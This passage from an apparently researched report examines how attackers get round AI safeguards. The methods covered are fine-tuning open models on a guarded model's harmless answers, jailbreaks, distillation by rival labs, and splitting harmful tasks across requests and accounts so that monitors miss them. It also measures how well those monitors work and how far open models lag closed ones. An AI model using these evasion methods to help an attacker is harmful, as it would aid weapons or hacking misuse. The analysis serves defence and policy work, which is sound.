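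Several controls support the conclusion that the improvement came from the frontier model's answers. When the open-weight models trained on answers they had written themselves, they gained little or got worse. A similar amount of text from free chemistry textbooks also didn't help. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly lower after training on it, and turning the textbooks into questions and answers made no real difference. The researchers also checked whether the training might only have repaired damage to the model's chemistry ability caused by removing its refusals. That damage was only a tenth as large as the later improvement.

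In another test, instead of training the model, they showed it some of Claude's harmless answers as examples when it attempted a harmful task. This recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and going from 20 examples to 50 didn't help. Jones and colleagues used a similar method for hacking scripts. The test differed from the training experiment in other details, but training looks like the stronger way to combine models.

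The improvement varied across the eight tasks and tended to be smallest on those about making a weapon's active substance. In one of these, the trained model gave a correct method in 11% of its answers, up from none before training. In another, it no longer gave a correct method that had appeared in 23% of its answers before training. If making the substance is the hard step, the harmless answers were least useful for the part an attacker most needs help with. Eight tasks are too few to be sure of this.

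### What increased the effect, and what safeguards still withheld

The same Llama model improved more with each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model used as the source, and answers from Claude 4 Opus brought it to 71.1%. However, the researchers kept the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as S throughout, so the 71.1% means that Llama closed most of the gap to a model that was less than a year old. How far it remained behind Claude 4 Opus is unknown. If Claude 4 Opus were twice as far ahead of the untrained Llama as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, 71% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be only about 36% of the gap to Claude 4 Opus.

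An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards was good enough, a trained Llama may soon be as well, however much better the newest models are by then. A developer could still take some comfort that its newest model may stay well ahead of anything trained on its harmless answers.

More training data also helped, but on some tasks the improvement levelled off after a few hundred examples, while on others it was still growing with the largest set the researchers tried.

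Answers about ordinary chemistry close to the harmful tasks recovered 34% of the gap in this comparison, while answers about biology and more distant kinds of chemistry recovered between 7% and 17%. This suggests that the improvement came from learning chemistry, and that copying Claude's style wasn't enough. A developer could therefore prevent most of the effect by restricting only a fairly narrow area of knowledge, but that area has many legitimate users.

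Kaunismaa and colleagues tested an experimental Claude system whose very strict filters refused 99.9% of their first set of questions, all of which were harmless. They then wrote other harmless questions that the filters allowed. After training on those answers, Llama recovered 49% of the gap, compared with 47% after training on answers from an unfiltered version of the model. The question sets were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the filters didn't noticeably reduce what the attacker gained, even though they had made the system useless to most chemists.

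Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses when safeguards allow only harmless answers. They used a jailbreak to obtain directly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, excluding any about the substances in the eight tasks. Training on those answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on comparable harmless answers recovered 33.7%, about a third less. They call this protection meaningful but point out that harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus helped more than harmful ones from the older model.

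But that comparison understates what the safeguards do. If Claude answered harmful questions freely, an attacker could ask it for the instructions instead of training a model. An attacker who must train a model also needs computing power and some skill, and ends up with a worse assistant. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could check who their users are before giving them access to advanced scientific help. They also suggest that developers of open-weight models test, before release, how much their models could gain from training on a frontier model's answers.

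### Distillation by rival developers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. If a rival distils a guarded model and publishes the weights of the result, attackers can get a better unguarded substitute for the guarded model without collecting any answers themselves.

American developers say this is happening on a huge scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. By October 2026, Anthropic had attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to the think tank SCSP's *China's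 Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

The US side also alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September. Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2's security skills, suggested that Z.ai might have distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported this suggestion but gave no supporting evidence, and Z.ai didn't respond to its request for comment.

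The evidence that Chinese developers collected answers is fairly specific. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic hasn't published the records behind these statements, and SCSP describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

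China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also described distillation as a common practice by which developers everywhere learn from one another's models, which defends the practice more than it denies that Chinese companies do it. Some evidence also comes from outside the American AI companies, in a Reuters review that found Chinese developers training smaller systems on the output of American models, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), though how common this is remains uncertain.

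It is much less clear how much the practice improved the models. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese developers' own engineering. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after US officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July, several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited the model's technical innovations.

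The dates also suggest that Fable 5 probably can't account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. Because of the suspension in June, the public had had less than four weeks' use of Fable 5 by July 23, when newspapers were covering the dispute over Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had no longer than that to collect answers. That might be enough for a final round of training, the stage the accusation describes.

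The particular danger of distillation is that it may give open-weight models more capability, or give it to them sooner. Anthropic argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is true, but users can also remove the safeguards from other open-weight models, no matter how the developer trained them.

Safeguards may also limit which capabilities a rival can copy. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 scored 32% on turning known software flaws into working attacks, while leading US models with their safeguards switched off scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone distilling Claude would collect many answers about general programming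 but few about attacks. If this is right, refusing a request keeps the answer from the person asking and also out of the next open-weight model.

The chemistry experiments make this plausible, since Kaunismaa and colleagues found that models learned more from harmful answers than from harmless ones, and little from answers on distant subjects. But there are simpler explanations. According to The Decoder, Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025, well before Fable 5 and its filters existed. The idea also assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, which is unproven. Even if blocked answers did hold Kimi K3 back, the protection may not last. Ruberry reported that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking.

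Cutting off one developer may not achieve much either. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that company's models. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also benefit from the Chinese models, and that some now build products on them.

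A developer has to detect distillation before it can prevent it, and the individual requests look innocent. Anthropic says it recognised distillation from the pattern of requests, with variations of the same one arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An attacker who wants to improve a model at one harmful task needs far fewer exchanges. Kaunismaa and colleagues got their main result with a few thousand answers, a small fraction of even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

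## Tests of whether a provider can spot a task split across requests and accounts

Anthropic could spot the distillation campaigns because they were huge. Someone who splits a harmful task between two models may need only a dozen answers from the guarded model, and the requests can look like other users' requests. Whether the provider can find them depends largely on how much it knows about who sent them.

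### What one request leaves out

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Both someone planning a break-in and the people who protect the company's network might ask these questions. A filter that checks only one question can't tell the intruder from the defenders, because they may use the same words.

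An example with invented numbers shows how a user's history can help a provider spot an attacker. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and every attacker asks the same five questions, while an ordinary user has a one in ten chance of asking each. If a user has asked a particular one of these questions, the chance that they are an attacker is still only about 1 in 1,000. If the same user has asked all five, the chance is about 91%, assuming ordinary users choose their questions independently.

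A stateful defence is designed to use this difference. But in practice, ordinary users don't choose their questions independently, and someone who works in security may well ask all five in a normal week. And an attacker who asks each question from a different account looks like five separate users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

### A test made of refused questions

A realistic test of monitoring needs tasks that an attacker would have some reason to bring to a guarded model. To build one, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test to make them harder and more plainly harmful. They kept a question only if three capable models (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and weaker unguarded models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving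 50 on biology and 15 on computer security.

In the main experiment, the attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to split each biology question into several more innocent-looking ones, send those to the guarded model, and choose an answer based on the replies. Brown and colleagues compared this with asking the guarded model directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. The table gives some of the scores from the paper's 2026 revision.

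| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the question beat the best jailbreak by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model most resistant to jailbreaks. The guarded models still refused more than half of the smaller questions, with GPT-5 answering 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%.

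The rise from 1.3% to 51% exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed. A refusal scores zero, while random guessing among four options scores 25%, so the most cautious models score far below chance when asked directly. The fair baseline is what the attacker could score without the guarded model. When Qwen2.5-7B divided the task and answered every part itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5's help added about 20 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 15.

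Even these gains are imprecise, because with only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points from the choice of questions alone. The format also helps the attacker, who in real life wouldn't have four candidate answers to check. The answer key is whatever the three capable models agreed on, so a mistake they shared would count as correct.

The answer key also limits what we can learn from the test about hard steps. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, which helped set the key, are open-weight models, so an attacker could have downloaded a model that agreed with the key on every question. None of the questions is therefore a hard step, even though the small model did poorly on them. In a further test, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and Qwen3-235B scored 73%, both well above the small model's score with GPT-5's help, though Qwen3's part in setting the key may have raised Qwen3-235B's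 score. GPT-5's answers added ten points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and nothing to Qwen3-235B's, while Gemini's answers added 20 and 12 points.

Most attackers would have done better to replace the small model than to combine it with GPT-5. Brown and colleagues defend the small model as a rough substitute for a person with limited skill. They also point out that a provider's service may be much faster than a model on the attacker's own computer, or may come with useful tools. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than GPT-5's scores suggest.

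### Watching one user

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect the divided questions. They gave Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, a mix of pieces from the refused questions and pieces from questions that frontier models answer freely. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Llama Guard's AUC was 0.60 on the divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the AUC to 0.76 and 0.89.

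They then built a monitor that keeps a history for each user. It scores every request and saves up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are, so that a long run of ordinary requests doesn't displace them. A language model reads the saved requests together and classifies the user as harmful or not. With Llama 3 70B, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history helps little when the model can't interpret it well.

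Even with an AUC of 0.86, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong when attackers are rare. At a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the flags from the monitor with memory were correct. That was still much better than judging each request alone, which gave correct flags 0.3% of the time when one request in 1,000 was harmful. A provider could use a monitor with memory to choose accounts for closer review, but would need more evidence before banning anyone.

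A provider also has to notice a split task in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. In some of these, the user splits a harmful task into smaller requests within a single conversation. This should be the easiest case for a stateful monitor, because the record contains every request.

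Several monitors separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones with an AUC of about 0.95. Pramod and colleagues then checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the task. With false alarms allowed on 10% of harmless conversations, the best monitor's first alarm fell in that window in half the cases, and most of the misses were alarms that came too early. Early and late alarms both count as misses on this measure, although early ones are more useful to a provider that wants to stop attacks. However, many early alarms were triggered by preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and ordinary users take similar steps.

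The monitors often flagged conversations in which the agent later refused, which suggests they partly reacted to the subject. A single model wrote nearly all the simulated conversations, so real ones may be harder to judge. A false alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a service with millions of users.

### Watching many accounts

Per-user monitoring assumes that the provider can trace a user's requests to one account. Davis Brown, who led the benchmark work, dropped this assumption in a later paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b planned hacking exercises and handed out the pieces to several copies of the guarded GPT-5.2. The copies worked in separate conversations that stood for different user accounts, and none was told the overall aim. On a set of difficult exercises,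 gpt-oss-120b solved none alone, but between 37% and 40% with the copies' help. A monitor that read each conversation separately almost always caught an attack split up within one conversation, but caught only about 20% of attacks spread over several accounts.

Their alternative compares requests from everyone:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts it in a group with similar requests from any account.
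3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together.
4. That model decides whether they look like parts of one attack and, if so, blocks the new request.

The system rarely reaches the last two steps, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. In the main trials, the researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while blocking a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor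 caught 55%, with about 1.5% of harmless conversations blocked.

Comparing accounts helped, but both monitors did worse as harmless traffic grew, and a real provider has far more of it than the test did. A provider that blocked 1.5% of harmless conversations would wrongly block 15,000 in every million. The scoring is also lenient, because an attacker who loses one request out of many may still finish the task. The paper says that the monitor "does not solve distributed misuse".

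Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attacks exposed faults that the researchers fixed in the final version. The attacks also showed that the monitor helps against ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try variants of it from different accounts, and the variants resemble each other.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further by assuming that the provider has no reliable information about accounts. They trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if they are about different things. A second model, which they left unchanged, limits false alarms about harmless requests on related subjects. On goals it hadn't seen in training, TwinGate caught more than 76% while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

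The monitor would be very useful if it did as well in practice as in the TwinGate test. But the test's harmless requests came mostly from general collections of chatbot questions, and the harmful ones from collections of dangerous requests, so a monitor might do well just by recognising dangerous subjects. Such a monitor would also block chemists and security engineers, who ask about those subjects every day.

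### Linking requests and collecting answers

Bowen Sun, who led the TwinGate work, also led the August 2026 paper that supplied the 91 tasks mentioned earlier. In it, Sun and colleagues ask how well even an ideal monitor could do against attackers with several accounts. They distinguish the requests a service can link, for example because they came from one account, from the requests whose answers one person collects. If fifty employees share a company account, the service can link all their requests, even though each employee may see only their own answers. An attacker with five unconnected accounts collects all the answers, but the service can't link the requests.

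Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program. One person who owns all three accounts would get the whole program, while three strangers would each get only a part. The service's records are the same either way, so no monitor that uses only those records can tell the two cases apart.

Sun and colleagues then calculated how many ordinary requests a service would have to refuse to stop a harmful task. Such a task needs several pieces, and ordinary users ask for each piece too. The service can stop the task by withholding just one piece, and it does the least damage by choosing the one that the fewest ordinary users want. It can't tell the attacker's request for that piece from the d ordinary ones, so it can block the attacker's only by refusing them all. If it refuses them all with probability r, it stops the task with probability r and refuses r × d ordinary requests on average.

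Let D be the sum of d over all the tasks, and let B be the number of ordinary requests the service is willing to refuse on average. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and the accounts give no clue about who is who, the lowest rate of attack success the service can achieve across all the tasks is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

The 91 tasks have 365 pieces, or about four each. In the simplest version, there is one matching harmless request for each piece. Then d is 1 for every task and D is 91. To stop every attack, the service has to refuse 91 of the 365 harmless requests, which is about 25%. If it is willing to refuse only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attackers succeed with probability

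$$1 - \frac{3.65}{91} \approx 0.96$$

The monitor in this calculation already has exact information about which piece each request would supply, so better understanding of language can't improve the result, but better information about accounts can. In a fuller version with 11,393 harmless requests, stopping every attack means refusing 17.5% of them if each harmless task arrives from a new account. If ordinary users keep returning under accounts that the service recognises, while the attacker uses new ones, the service can stop every attack by refusing sensitive pieces to new accounts. It then refuses 0.8% of the harmless requests.

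Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. The researchers randomly assigned harmless requests to accounts in 800 simulated arrangements, which made users recognisable to varying degrees. They allowed the service to refuse 1% of the matching requests. Attack success had a median of 80% and fell between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten arrangements. If attackers can retry after a refusal and learn from what gets through, the service loses most of the advantage of recognising users.

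Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical monitors, including TwinGate and an adaptation of the clustering monitor. They allowed each one to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the main set of tasks, the best monitor that stayed within both limits still let 98% of attacks succeed, and TwinGate and the clustering monitor stopped none. Most of the eight were good at recognising which requests supplied a sensitive piece, but they blocked attackers and ordinary users who wanted the same piece at nearly the same rate. When the researchers gave a monitor the missing information about who was collecting the answers, it stopped every attack and refused no harmless requests.

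Accidental differences in the data can make monitors look better in these tests than they are. The matching harmless requests all began with the same stock text, which the attack requests didn't have. Several monitors appeared to tell the two apart almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once the researchers deleted that text. Brown and colleagues' test of single requests might have a milder version of this problem. Its harmful and harmless pieces came from different sets of questions, so a trained detector could have learned differences in style or subject unrelated to intent.

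### Where the limit applies

The 91 tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and Sun and colleagues selected them in ways that suit the argument. They began with 500, of which 262 needed the guarded model's help and could be divided into pieces it would supply. They then kept the 91 for which they could generate at least ten harmless requests matching every piece. The experiments show what happens when such tasks exist, but don't measure how common they are among the things attackers want to do.

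If one necessary piece of an attack has almost no innocent use, d in the formula is close to zero, and the service can stop the attack simply by refusing that piece to everybody. The 91 tasks exclude this case by design, because every piece had to have plenty of harmless matches. For real tasks, d would depend on how many people ask for each piece in ordinary work. A provider could estimate this from its own records, but the researchers had to generate the harmless requests themselves.

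The 25% refusal rate applies only to harmless requests for the sensitive pieces. If those make up one request in 1,000, refusing a quarter of them turns away one request in 4,000 overall. A provider might accept that to prevent a serious attack, but the refusals would fall on a small group of people, such as security engineers who need those answers for their jobs.

Checking the identity of people in that group is one way to reduce the damage. Sun and colleagues list several remedies, which all either give the provider new information or limit what someone can do with the answers. Reliable identity checks could connect an attacker's accounts, which would let a monitor assess their requests together. Charging for new accounts, or slowing their creation, makes it harder for an attacker to keep opening new ones. A provider can also control how people use the answers, for example by running model-written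 code only in a closed environment. Brown and colleagues also argue for identity or payment checks, and mention the rules that require banks to know their customers.

### What providers do across accounts

A provider has to keep some record of requests to compare them over time, and many business customers want a promise that it won't. Anthropic says its filters can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together, and gave this as its reason for the 30-day retention rule on its most capable models. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow".

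OpenAI, by contrast, kept offering its most capable models to approved businesses without retention. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the Anthropic models, and Anthropic dropped its retention requirement less than three months after it began, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. A competitor with a different policy can thus weaken a developer's safeguards even if no attacker switches models.

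According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the company's safety systems have judged each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to find patterns across related interactions without letting staff read them. If it links requests only within one customer's account, it will miss a task split across several accounts. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

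Many people use a model through another company's product, and the provider may see all of them as a single customer. OpenAI therefore asks these companies to attach a stable code to each person's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the codes as recommended but not required. If suspicious hacking activity passes a certain threshold, however, OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible when it has a code for them, and otherwise the whole organisation. OpenAI also asks the companies to prevent people it has blocked from opening new accounts, which leaves the companies to recognise those people when they return.

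OpenAI introduced its own identity check in April 2025. Organisations must submit a government-issued ID to use some advanced models, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to The Technology Express. Sun and colleagues recommend putting this sort of burden on new accounts. An attacker with a single ID would need more than four years to verify twenty organisations, though stolen or borrowed IDs would shorten that. One analyst pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that the check covers organisations and not the individuals who use their accounts.

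The distillation campaigns show how easy accounts can be to get without such checks. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. This is a large-scale version of the situation Sun and colleagues describe, in which one collector uses many accounts and many people's requests pass through the same network.

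Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says fraudsters often exploited. Stricter enforcement also produces mistakes, and appeals give a hint of how many. In the second half of 2025, users filed about 52,000 appeals against bans and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 of them, or 3%, according to its *Transparency Hub*. That isn't an error rate, because the bans were for many reasons and some wrongly banned users won't have appealed.

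An attacker who divides a task between two companies' models leaves each company with only part of the record. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers and cloud providers. The same channels could carry warnings about other kinds of misuse. Those channels can't cover the steps an attacker carries out with a downloaded model, because no provider has a record of them.

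## Measurements of how far unguarded models trail guarded ones

When an attacker does part of a job with a downloaded model, the result depends on how good downloaded models are. Testers usually express this as a lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed frontier model and a comparable one appearing in an open-weight model. A developer that refuses a request withholds something attackers can't get elsewhere for a long time if the lag is several years, but very little if it is a few weeks.

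### Measuring a lag

A tester gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and subtracts the release dates:

$$L = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{t_{\text{closed}} : s_{\text{closed}} \ge s_{\text{open}}\}$$

Here t is a model's release date and s is its score.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16. On a set of short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, a lag of 131 days, or a little over four months. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, a lag of 204 days, or almost seven months. AISI's overall estimate is four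 to seven months.

Each of the 70 short tasks tested one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest usually take someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and still did when the institute used 96 tasks and let the models process twenty times as much text on each.

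The long attack has 32 steps in a simulated company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long job. They treat this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because they have only a few such networks. The network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

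In the institute's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the lag appears to have shortened. But the new range describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

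The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. A lag measured in months doesn't capture this difference in price, which may matter more than the lag to a criminal who attacks thousands of targets.

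### Other measurements

In a separate test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which puts it four months behind. In overall ability it only matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. CAISI combines many tests into one score by estimating how able each model is and how hard each task is. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would turn an even chance into about 91%.

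A month after GLM-5.2 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. According to TechInformed, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far K3 was behind the US models.

Yet K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The first model to finish it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The lag in completing this attack at all was therefore about three months. The joint test's tasks on known software flaws all involved the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading US models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, in 20 of 41 cases on average. K3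 never achieved it, so the lag for that ability was still growing and its eventual length was unknown.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January, slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The lag was longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a similar index in October 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

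GLM-5.3 was still a big improvement on GLM-5.2. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the new model more than doubled the old one's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though leading closed models did better.

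The newest official measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December 8. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November, so the lag is four months counting to the model's release, or five counting to the weights. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42.

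| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| US combined hacking score, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US overall score, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| General ability index, May 2026 | Best at each time | Average over several months | 4 months |
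| Hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
| UK networks with stronger security, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

### Why the figures differ

A model can be ahead on one test and far behind on another. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GPT-6 Astra solved the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every run it completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved it. That network has no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own.

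Some tests are too easy to reveal a lag. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98% for GLM-5.2 and 95% for Claude Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was far ahead at hacking. When nearly every model scores close to 100%, a few lucky answers can determine whether the earliest closed model to match an open one is old or new.

Lags also tend to be longer on private tests, whose makers keep the questions secret. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private ones and four to six months on public ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public test of fixing real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was well behind even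 the older Opus 4.6.

The likely reason is that developers train their models, intentionally or not, on the public questions or similar ones. Another possible reason is that the testers ran the open model badly, since a faulty installation can lower its scores. CAISI guarded against this by checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. A real company's network resembles a private test more than a public one, because no developer has trained a model on it, so the longer lags are probably closer to what an attacker would experience on unfamiliar work.

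Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if GPT-5 counts as Kimi K2.6's equal, but five months if the comparison requires a model with a higher score, in this case Gemini 3 Pro. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the gaps between these models, so testers can't choose between the two estimates with much confidence.

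The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one, if better closed models already exist. These figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched, but the capabilities of today's best closed model may take more or less time to spread. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one open-weight model has since done so.

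Attackers may do somewhat better with an open-weight model than the testers did. The UK institute made no special effort to maximize GLM-5.2's performance, whereas an attacker can adapt the model to one kind of task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both made by further training their developers' existing models, so a model can be improved a lot without building a new one from scratch. Few attackers could afford training on that scale, but a government might.

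### Closed and open are not the same as guarded and unguarded

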